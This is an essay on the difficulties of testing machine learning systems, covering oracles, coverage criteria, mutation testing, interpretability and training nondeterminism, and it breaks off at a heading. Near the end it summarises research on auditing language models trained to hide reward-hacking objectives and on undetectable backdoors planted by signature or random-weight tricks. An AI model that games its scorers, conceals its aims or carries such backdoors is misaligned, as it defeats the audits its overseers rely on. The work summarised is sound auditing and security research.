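# Why machine learning systems are hard to test

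## What does a software test assume, and what does machine learning change?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking that it behaves as intended. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the program's rules from examples, instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Spam filters, speech transcription, medical image readers and chatbots work this way. Engineers have decades of practice in testing hand-written programs, but much of that practice works poorly on learned ones. Most research on the problem is fairly recent. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers and found that 85% of the literature had appeared since 2016.

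### A conventional test

A textbook by Kästner (2025), *Machine Learning in Production*, uses a function called next_date as its example of ordinary software. The function takes a year, a month and a day and returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar. A test of it fits on one line:

`assert next_date(1900, 2, 28) == (1900, 3, 1)`

The line runs the function on 28 February 1900 and raises an error unless it returns 1 March. The year 1900 was not a leap year, but a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will return 29 February. A single wrong date is a bug, even if the function gets 99% of dates right or the team decides the error is too rare to be worth fixing.

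This test depends on four conditions. First, somebody knows the right answer before the test runs, here from the rules of the calendar. Second, the result is repeatable, so if a test passed yesterday and fails today, something has changed. Third, a programmer can read the function, split it into parts, such as leap years and month rollover, and test each part alone. Fourth, a fault causes a crash or a plainly wrong value on some input that reaches it. Conventional software sometimes breaks these conditions. The right answer to a physical simulation is unknown, and programs that do several things at once do not always give the same result twice. But engineers can usually treat these as special cases. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) lists similar assumptions in conventional development, namely that identical inputs give identical outputs, that the code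 repository is the single source of truth, and that testing code against specifications assures quality.

Engineers name most tests by how much of the program they run. A unit test, like the line above, quickly checks one small piece of code in isolation. An integration test runs several components together, such as next_date inside a booking form that writes to a database. A system test runs the whole product, for instance by booking a room as a customer would and checking that the right confirmation email arrives. A regression test is instead named for its purpose, which is to check that a change has not broken behaviour that used to work. Many teams rerun all their regression tests automatically after every change. This routine depends heavily on repeatable results, and a team soon learns to ignore a flaky test, one that can pass and then fail when nothing has changed.

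### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. For next_date, the oracle is the calendar. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that many programs have no oracle. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one exists in principle but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. The clearest example is a program written to find an unknown answer. Davis and Weyuker had remarked, in a line that Zhang and colleagues quote, that nobody would need such a program if they already had the answer.

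"Non-testable" is slightly overstated, because there are partial substitutes for an oracle. One is the pseudo-oracle, a separate program for the same task whose outputs the tester compares with those of the program under test. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Agreement is less conclusive, because independent implementations can contain the same errors (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022, *Software Testing for Machine Learning*). Another substitute is metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs relate to each other as they should, without needing the right answer for any of them.

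A missing oracle is the exception in conventional software but close to the norm in machine learning, because people turn to learning when they cannot write the rules down. Kästner compares two function descriptions. The description of a function for computing tax deductions refers the programmer to the relevant part of the US tax code. The description of a function for transcribing an audio file gives only the purpose, which is to return the text spoken in the recording. No document defines when a transcript of mumbled words and half-finished sentences is correct or good enough. Breck, Cai and colleagues, Google engineers who drew up a list of 28 tests and monitoring checks from production experience, also found that specific tests are hard to write when nobody can state in advance what a model should predict.

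### How a learned system is made

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 customer messages a day and wants software to send each one to the right team. The retailer chooses ten categories: billing, refunds, delivery, damaged goods, account access, cancellations, product questions, technical faults, complaints, and everything else. A program that assigns inputs to categories is called a classifier.

Staff first collect perhaps 50,000 old messages and label each one with a category. They keep some out of training as a test set for estimating accuracy later. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, lists noisy labels, missing values, ambiguous annotation and unrepresentative samples as problems that can arise at this stage. For example, the retailer might have collected only emails when half its customers now write through a chat window.

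Training code then turns each message into numbers and feeds them to a model, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that start at random values. For each message, the formula produces ten probabilities, one per category. A mistake in this code might cut off every message after the greeting, or shuffle the messages without shuffling their labels, so that the model trains on messages paired with the wrong labels.

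To improve the weights, the training code needs a measure of how bad the current predictions are. This is the loss. A common choice for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the labelled category. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. The code next computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

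new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Training repeats this update many thousands of times on small batches of messages. Programmers can calculate the loss incorrectly (averaging over the wrong set of numbers is an easy mistake), choose a step size so large that the weights never settle, or leave part of the model out of the updates.

Training produces a file of weights. Even when every step runs as intended, the weights may fit the training messages too closely and do poorly on new ones. Serving code loads the file, prepares each incoming message as the training code did, and picks the category with the highest probability. If it prepares the text differently or loads last month's file, the predictions suffer. The surrounding product consists of the queues, the screens on which staff correct wrong categories, and the rule that sends messages from business customers elsewhere.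 The product can put a correctly classified message in the wrong queue.

The retailer's own code runs on a framework, a library such as PyTorch that supplies the mathematical operations, and the framework can have bugs of its own. Zhang and colleagues note that low accuracy is typically a combined effect of the data, the training code and the framework, and that errors can grow or shrink as they pass from one to another. A tester who sees only the final accuracy therefore has little evidence of the cause.

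### The four conditions, applied to the message classifier

The message "You charged me twice for a blender that never came" could go to billing, refunds or delivery, and two experienced clerks might reasonably disagree about which. The labels in the test set record what one clerk chose. Seca describes the data as the oracle in machine learning, and a fallible one. In Seca's example, either "bucket" or "oranges" would be a fair label for a photograph of a bucket of oranges, but a dataset may accept only one. The retailer has no labels for the 2,000 messages that will arrive tomorrow, because it built the classifier to avoid having to produce them.

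The assumption that a repeated test gives the same result also fails, though authors disagree about how much this matters. Marijan and Gotlieb treat non-determinism as intrinsic to machine learning, saying that a learned component can give different outputs in consecutive runs even when inputs and preconditions stay the same. Kästner replies, in effect, that most models are deterministic once trained, so repeating a question doesn't help find the right answer, and that the real problem is the missing specification, not statistical noise. The two accounts partly concern different stages. If the retailer retrains its classifier from another random start, it will get different weights and somewhat different mistakes, but a single trained classifier will mostly give the same message the same category each time. Chatbots and other generative models add further variation because they often choose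 their words partly at random. Kästner's point seems more basic, because even perfect repeatability would leave the blender message without an agreed answer.

A tester also cannot read the classifier as they would read next_date, because it has no identifiable line for refunds like the one next_date has for leap years. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, call such learned logic essentially a black box. Nor can a tester test the billing part alone, since the same weights typically contribute to all ten categories. Coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program a set of tests has run, also loses most of its meaning. In a simple network, one message on any topic can run every line of the code that evaluates the formula, so a single test may reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

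Testers also expect a fault to be noticeable. Suppose the training code converts all text to lower case but the serving code does not. Nothing crashes, and every message still receives one of the ten valid categories. Most are still right, but accuracy falls from 95% to perhaps 91%. A defect that raises no error and shows only as a worse result, if at all, is called a silent bug. Conventional programs have silent bugs too, but a tester who tries an input that triggers one can usually recognise the wrong output. Here, each misfiled message looks just like the mistakes the retailer had already agreed to accept.

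### Code defects, data defects and model errors

Suppose the classifier sends "Where is my refund?" to the delivery team. The cause could be a code defect, such as the training code numbering the categories in one order and the serving code reading them in another. Correcting one line would fix this without retraining.

The fault could also be in the data. For a year, staff filed refund requests for lost parcels under "delivery", and the model learned to do the same. The code is correct, so the retailer has to relabel the messages and retrain the model.

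The code and the labels may also both be correct while the model is wrong about this message, perhaps because most of the training messages that began "Where is my" were about parcels. This is a model error, and there is no faulty line of code or label to correct. Training on more examples of refund requests might help, but might also cause new mistakes elsewhere.

The wrong output is identical in all three cases, and people call all three "bugs", but the retailer should expect model errors. At 2,000 messages a day, a classifier with 95% accuracy misfiles about 100 of them even when nothing is broken. So one wrong output does not prove there is a defect, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) also observes. If a team writes 20 unit tests, each requiring the right category for one randomly chosen message, a working classifier with 95% accuracy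 passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 such tests, the probability falls below 1%.

The opposite inference is no safer. A classifier that reaches 95% may contain a defect without which it would have reached 97%.

Not all definitions in the literature distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues define a machine learning bug as any imperfection in a machine learning item that makes existing conditions differ from required ones. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) objects that, applied to classification, this makes every disagreement between a prediction and its label a bug. It also points out that any one failure has many similar failures close to it, so a tester can collect thousands of failing inputs and learn very little. Under its own definition, a bug must be something developers could use to improve the model. Kästner would drop the term "model bug"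 and speak only of fit or accuracy. The objection to Zhang and colleagues' definition has force, but the definition is defensible if "required" refers to what the retailer actually requires. If the retailer requires 95% of messages to be classified correctly, one misfiled refund request does not violate the requirement. The retailer may add stricter requirements for particular inputs, for instance that a report of a burning battery must never be classified as "everything else". Seca recommends checking a hand-picked set of inputs in this way. For those inputs, somebody has written a small piece of specification, so a single wrong answer counts as a failure.

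### Testing and measuring accuracy

Much of the retailer's system is written logic, which ordinary tests can check. To check the order of the categories, an engineer can give the serving code ten made-up probabilities, with the largest in the position for refunds, and assert that it returns "refunds". The test needs no trained model and has one right answer. Engineers can test the loss calculation, the text preparation and the routing to queues in the same way. Only the learned logic, the behaviour that comes from the weights, lacks a specification to test against.

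For learned logic the usual substitute is measurement. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model h as the probability that its prediction matches the true label on future data:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)]

Here x is an input drawn from that future data, h(x) is the model's prediction and c(x) is the true label. Nobody can compute this quantity, because the future data do not exist yet. A team can estimate it by computing the share of correct predictions on its held-out test set, but the estimate is good only if the test messages resemble future ones and are labeled correctly.

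Marijan and Gotlieb attribute some of the confusion in the field to two communities using the word "testing" differently. Machine learning researchers use it to mean estimating a model's accuracy on held-out data. Software testers use it to mean a broader search for faults, which also checks whether the model works with the components around it and meets requirements such as robustness and efficiency. Professional terminology has begun to include both meanings. In 2022 ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, added "ML model testing" to its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* as a separate test level, which checks whether a model meets required performance criteria.

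A measurement becomes a test when somebody sets a threshold for it, such as more than 90% accuracy on the held-out set. Such a test can run automatically after every change, like any other, but it is only as good as its measure, and average accuracy can hide serious failures. In Kästner's example of cancer screening, where about one patient in 2,000 has the disease, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every case. The retailer's classifier could misfile every report of damaged goods and still reach 95% if such reports are rare enough. When an accuracy test does fail, it does not point to a line of code. Alenezi describes a learned system's behaviour as a function of the code, data, feature definitions, weights, any prompts and the execution environment, and a change in any of these could have lowered the accuracy.

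## What can a tester learn by looking inside a trained model?

When a conventional program fails an accuracy test, an engineer reads its code. The retailer's engineers can also open their classifier, see every weight, and print each intermediate number it computes for a given message. These numbers are hard to interpret because they have no stated meaning, but none of them are hidden, so the phrase "black box" is slightly misleading.

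How much a tester can learn by looking inside a trained model depends on the kind of model. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has one weight for each word in each category. An engineer who finds a large weight linking "Tuesday" to refunds has good reason to look at the training data. A small decision tree can be read almost like next_date. A deep network passes the message through many layers, each of which combines all the outputs of the layer before, so the effect of any one weight depends on thousands or millions of others. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) remarks that the rules of such a network are mostly unknown even to its developers.

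This opacity prevents testers from doing several things they normally do routinely. A reviewer cannot check the logic against a requirement, such as the retailer's rule about burning batteries, because no weight corresponds to that requirement. Someone who reads next_date sees the rule for century years and tries 1900, but the classifier has no branches that a tester could read to choose a message to try. When an output is wrong, the engineer cannot step through the program to find the faulty line.

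### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed using neurons, the units of a deep network, in place of the missing branches. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, often ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later layers for that input. They therefore treated a neuron roughly as a tester treats a program statement, as something a test either exercises or doesn't. For most of the systems they examined, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

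Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold t:

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

A very small example shows what the measure leaves out. Suppose a network should return the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), but has learned to compute

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

It has two neurons, one for each term. The input (1, 0) activates the first neuron and gives 1, and the input (0, 1) activates the second and also gives 1. With t = 0, these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage, and both pass. But (1, 1) gives 2 instead of 1. Whenever both inputs are positive, the output is too high by the smaller of the two. The network is also wrong when both inputs are negative, since it then returns 0. A test can reveal these faults only if it activates both neurons or neither, and neuron coverage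 does not count such combinations.

Conventional coverage has the same weakness, since a test suite can run every line of a program without running every combination of lines. The weakness matters more in a neural network, where nearly all the behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues motivate their measure with an image classifier that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a clown. Photographs of an ordinary nose and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing this error.

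Coverage also doesn't measure whether an output is correct, so a tester still needs an oracle. DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, uses several networks trained for the same task as pseudo-oracles for one another. It starts from an unlabelled input on which the networks agree. It then computes gradients as in training, but holds the weights fixed and changes the input in small steps to make one network disagree with the rest and to activate more neurons. Across 15 networks and five datasets, the tool found thousands of such disagreements. In one, a driving network that steered correctly on a road image turned towards the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Like any pseudo-oracle, the method misses errors that all the compared networks share, and Marijan and Gotlieb note that even full neuron coverage does not change this.

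### Does higher coverage find more faults?

DeepXplore's results did not settle whether coverage was responsible for them, because the tool was also searching for disagreement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the search was the likelier cause. Much of the evidence for coverage came from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to change a model's prediction. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found such examples nearly everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find many of them whether or not it raises coverage.

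Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the relationship on a larger scale, using six networks that classified images and two that chose steering angles. They modified two standard algorithms for producing adversarial examples by adding a term that rewarded spreading activity evenly over the neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They then correlated the suites' neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, separately for each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two algorithms and four coverage thresholds.

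Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or above), and both came from the same small digit-recognition network. Thirty-three were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images (in 44 of 64 correlations) and sometimes with test suites whose predictions fell mostly into a few categories.

The added term competes with the attack, and the average attack success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may therefore come from this trade-off and would not appear in tests collected another way. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn mainly against using coverage as the objective when generating tests, and do not call it useless. They also count only successful adversarial attacks as defects, which excludes the code and data defects that the retailer would want to find.

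Defenders of coverage mostly accept that the original measure is too crude and offer finer ones. One family divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that coverage under these criteria still depends more on the number of tests than on their diversity. They compared the 10,000 real test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with suites made by adding random noise to only 100 of those images. The results below, for one common image network, show how much coverage each suite added to that of the training data.

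| Test suite | Sections covered (k = 10) | NLC, the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real images | 8.89% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.01% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.50% | 0.47 |

The older criterion rates the noisy copies as more than four times as thorough as the real images. The new criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), ranks the real images first. It measures how widely the outputs of neurons in a layer vary across the test suite, and how they vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it sums the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². The network's score is the sum over its layers.

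Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC is not really a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite is at least as thorough. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and ignored any test that failed to raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the value is 62.5; if +10 and −10 come first, only those two count and the value is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, and noted that NLC has no upper limit,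 so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. They accept that it may be useful for guiding automatic test generation.

Kim and colleagues also question the ranking in the table. The network may process noisy copies quite differently even when they look alike to a person, and a suite made entirely of rare cases could be varied and good at finding faults while covering little. The second point matters more for finding bugs, because even a perfect measure of diversity would not show whether diverse tests find more faults.

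Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examine a version of that question in language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Their experiment has a control that much of the earlier work lacked. They began with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Both sets contained similar small changes to characters or words, but the changes left the prediction unchanged in one set and made it wrong in the other. Adding either set to the original inputs raised coverage, but the misclassified inputs raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. Most of the gain therefore came from the inputs being new. On BERT, the original form of neuron coverage with a low threshold had already reached 100% on the unaltered inputs, so it could not rise.

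In the same experiments, coverage worked better as a measure of variety. It rose as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the inputs became more varied, and in 30 of 33 when they included more categories. A retailer could reasonably use a coverage criterion to notice that a new batch of test messages closely resembles the old one, though counting messages per category would take less work. The evidence gives little support for treating high coverage as a sign that the classifier has few faults.

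### Mutation testing

A more direct way to judge a set of tests is to plant a fault and see whether any test fails. In conventional software this is called mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as deleting the century rule from next_date, and reruns the tests. The changed program is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. The test for 28 February 1900 kills this mutant. If a suite contains only dates from 2023, the mutant survives, and the tester learns that the suite needs some century years.

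Deep learning code is mostly a short series of calls to a framework, so mutating its operators at random imitates few of the mistakes developers make. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) instead starts from three published collections of real deep learning faults, leaving out those that always crash, since any test would catch them. It derives 35 kinds of mutation from the remaining faults and implements 24. The tool can mislabel some training examples, delete others, change the step size or remove an activation function such as ReLU. It then trains a model from the altered code or data and evaluates it on the test set.

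Unlike next_date, the mutant takes more than one run to judge. Retraining changes some of a model's answers even when the code is correct, so a difference between the original model and the mutant may be due to chance. DeepCrime therefore trains each of them 20 times and compares the two sets of accuracies. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and at least half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of at least 0.5).

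Suppose the retailer's correct code gives an average accuracy of 95.0% over 20 trainings, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A mutant that discards a tenth of the training messages averages 94.9%. Chance could easily produce that difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the mutant survives. A second mutant relabels half of the refund requests as deliveries and averages 93%, which is five standard deviations lower, so the test set kills it. A third mutant mislabels every report of damaged goods, but the test set contains only three such reports among 5,000 messages. Even if the model misfiles all three, accuracy falls by only 0.06 points, and this mutant survives too. The first mutant may be harmless, but the third survives because the test set has too few reports of damaged goods, and the retailer should collect more.

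DeepCrime separates the two kinds of survivor by comparing the test set with the training data, on the reasoning that a model is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of deleting training data. If the training set detects the fault whenever more than 5% of the data is missing, but the test set detects it only from 25%, then the test set covers 25% to 99% out of a possible 5% to 99%, for a mutation score of 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. In experiments on five systems, these scores separated weak test sets from strong ones better than those of DeepMutation++, an earlier tool that alters a model's weights after training. *DeepMetis* (2021) builds on this by generating new test inputs aimed at the surviving mutants.

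Kim and colleagues used the same tool to check one of the assumptions behind NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked a set of slightly perturbed images below the ordinary test set, because the perturbations had not changed any predictions. Of 101 DeepCrime mutants, the ordinary images killed 44 and the perturbed ones killed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that perturbed images are not necessarily the weaker test.

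Retraining makes the method slow. Running DeepCrime's 24 mutations at one setting each takes 480 training runs, and the tool tries some mutations at several settings. This might be tolerable for a message classifier that trains in ten minutes, but it is infeasible for a large language model. Altering the weights directly avoids the retraining. *MuFF* (2025) describes a tool that does this. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that the tool produces mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

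Mutants made by altering a trained model take less computation than mutants made before training, but they are also less like real faults. Ahmed and colleagues took bugs and their fixes from four public collections, made mutants of the fixed versions in both ways, and trained each model several times. For every test input, they estimated the probability that it would reveal the mutant and the probability that it would reveal the real bug. Inputs that revealed mutants made before training were significantly more likely to reveal the real bug than inputs that revealed mutants made afterward. One would expect this, because a developer's mistake influences the whole of training, while noise is added to the weights only after training.

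Even a realistic mutant is evidence only about faults of its own kind. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) found this for probabilistic programs (statistical models written as code). They automated 17 checks recommended by a widely used textbook and compared them with the faults that a standard Python mutation tool injects. The tool's mutations did not capture the faults the checks were meant to find. DeepCrime's mutations are based on better evidence, but each mutant contains only one fault, while real systems often have several at once.

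### Explanations as a debugging tool

Explanation methods are meant to help a person understand why a model gave a particular answer, whereas coverage and mutation testing are ways of choosing or grading tests. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. If a classifier chose billing for "You charged me twice for a blender that never came", an attribution might highlight "charged" and "twice". One simple version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input value, which measures how much the output would change if that value changed slightly. For images, the result is usually a heat map.

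These methods can reveal some bugs but miss others. If the heat map for a picture of a dog highlights the grass, the model has probably learned the wrong thing. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers with known faults and applied a range of attribution methods to them. The methods revealed a model that relied on the background of the picture, but they did not reliably show that a model had learned from mislabelled examples. With some methods, the heat maps hardly changed even when the researchers replaced weights in the upper layers with random ones, which ruins a model. Such maps depend mostly on the edges and shapes in the picture, so they can look sensible whatever the model has learned.

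Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw the model's predictions and attributions, then judged whether the model was ready for sale. They mostly failed to identify defective models from the attributions, and relied on whether the predicted breeds were right. A person who knows the breeds can sensibly do this without an explanation method.

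Someone who suspects that a model relies on the background can easily spot this in a heat map. In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case where the user does not know what to look for. They trained models on images, including medical X-rays, to which they had added a signal that gave away the label. Some signals were visible, such as a small tag, and others were harder to see, such as a slight blur. They tested attributions, explanations based on human-chosen concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially for the blur. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model was not using, which would send a developer looking for a bug that does not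 exist.

So explanations are more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one. If the retailer suspects that its classifier relies on the customer's email signature, looking at attributions is an easy first check. Deleting the signatures and rerunning the classifier on the messages would be a more direct test.

### Interpretability of language models

More recent work tries to identify what the network computes internally, instead of scoring parts of the input. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret and is also a reason to doubt that neurons are the right units for coverage. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They then label each feature by reading the texts that activate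 it.

By studying features instead of neurons, researchers can sometimes trace a wrong output to an internal cause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Their analysis suggested that the model answers by default that it doesn't know, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress it, although the model could not recall any of his papers. This kind of analysis is much closer to a debugger's trace than a heat map is. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it traces an approximation of the model, which can differ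 from the original. Even when a trace identifies a cause, it doesn't show how to fix the problem, because there is no line of code to edit.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested a different task, finding a fault that the investigators did not already know about. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high ratings from the automated scorers used in its training by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. The extra access clearly helped, but the teams knew that there was something to find, and the result does not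 show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to the internal methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from a model's internal activity. Detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activity. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it is of little use against a fault that nobody has thought of. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered that case in *AuditBench*. They trained one of 14 unwanted behaviours into each of 56 language models, which did not admit to the behaviour when asked, and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models helped in some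 cases, but the investigator did best with tools limited to sending prompts and reading the answers.

All these experiments used planted behaviours, because otherwise nobody could score the results. They show that interpretability can find some planted faults. They give no way to estimate how many faults remain when an investigation finds nothing, and none of the methods can certify that a fault is absent.

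### Undetectable backdoors

Inspection may fail to find one kind of fault, the backdoor, for a mathematical reason. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model give an output of an attacker's choosing when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can insert a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes searches that would take longer than the age of the universe.

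"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to build a classifier with a hidden backdoor. The first works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a piece of data so that anyone can verify the signature but nobody else can forge it. Suppose a contractor trains the retailer's classifier and adds a component that reads certain details of each message as data with a signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the category. The contractor can alter any message slightly so that it carries a valid signature. A tester without the key cannot feasibly produce even one message that the altered classifier and the original would categorize differently, because that would require forging a signature. The two classifiers therefore have practically the same accuracy on any realistic test set. This result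 assumes that secure signature schemes exist, and it covers only testers who send inputs and observe outputs. An engineer who studied the network itself might notice the component that verifies signatures.

The second construction works even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern, and does everything else correctly. To tell the two distributions apart, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are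 regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple kind of random ReLU network, under a different hardness assumption.

If the assumptions hold, no general-purpose test can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor, whether the test examines outputs or weights. Better interpretability tools would not change this for the models that the second construction covers. The theorem does not show that a supplier can hide a backdoor in every network from someone who reads its weights, or that real suppliers do this. An undetectable backdoor can still be removable. In the second construction, the supplier cheats only when choosing the random numbers, so a retailer that reran the training with its own random numbers would get a model without the backdoor.

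The theorem also implies very little about ordinary bugs. The backdoor is undetectable because somebody designed it so that finding a triggering input is as hard as breaking a cryptographic scheme. A mismatch between upper and lower case in the serving code has no such protection, and it affects ordinary messages. A tester can find it at once by comparing the text the model receives in training with the text it receives in serving. An accidental fault that affects only rare inputs may still escape notice for years, but a tester who thinks of the right input will find it without a secret key.

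## Why does the same training code produce different models?

If the retailer trains its classifier on Monday and again on Tuesday with the same code and messages, the two versions will normally have different weights and make some different mistakes. What a tester learned by inspecting Monday's weights may not hold for Tuesday's.

### Sources of randomness

Some of the randomness is deliberate. Training code draws the initial weights at random because neurons that started out identical would receive the same updates and never learn different things. It shuffles the training examples, often before every epoch (one pass through the training data), so that the model does not fit one kind of example at a time. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each picture, a technique called data augmentation. Many networks also use dropout, which sets a random selection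 of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step to make the network less reliant on a few neurons.

A pseudo-random number generator makes all these choices. It starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. An engineer who fixes the seed gets the same initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout in every run. One program can contain several generators, and it is easy to miss one. For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) set four separate seeds in their TensorFlow programs.

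Seeds do not control the low-level libraries that carry out the arithmetic. Pham and colleagues describe three ways these libraries introduce differences. When several processes prepare data in parallel, they may finish in a different order each time. Some libraries try several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may vary from run to run. A graphics processor may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding.

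Engineers can turn off most of the nondeterminism in training, but doing so makes training slower. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, put the slowdown at about 15% for cuDNN, the library they tested. Running everything on a single processor thread would remove the remaining differences, but Pham and colleagues estimate that many models would then take months or years to train.

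### Varying one source at a time

One would expect new initial weights to matter far more than a rounding difference. In one of Summers and Dinneen's tests, the output of a single operation differed by only 0.003%. To compare the sources of variation, they trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained 100 models for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed.

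| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The rows are almost the same. Two partial combinations of sources gave standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.22 points. If each source contributed independently, all four together should give about 0.47 points, nearly twice what Summers and Dinneen measured.

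The last column matters more to a tester than the middle one. The network was about 90% accurate, so each model misclassified roughly 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. Two models whose accuracies differed by less than a percentage point still classified more than 1,000 images differently.

This network did not use dropout, but a small language model in the same study did. For the language model, varying dropout and similar random operations had practically the same effect as varying the initial weights. Pairs of models disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions in both cases.

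### A change of one bit

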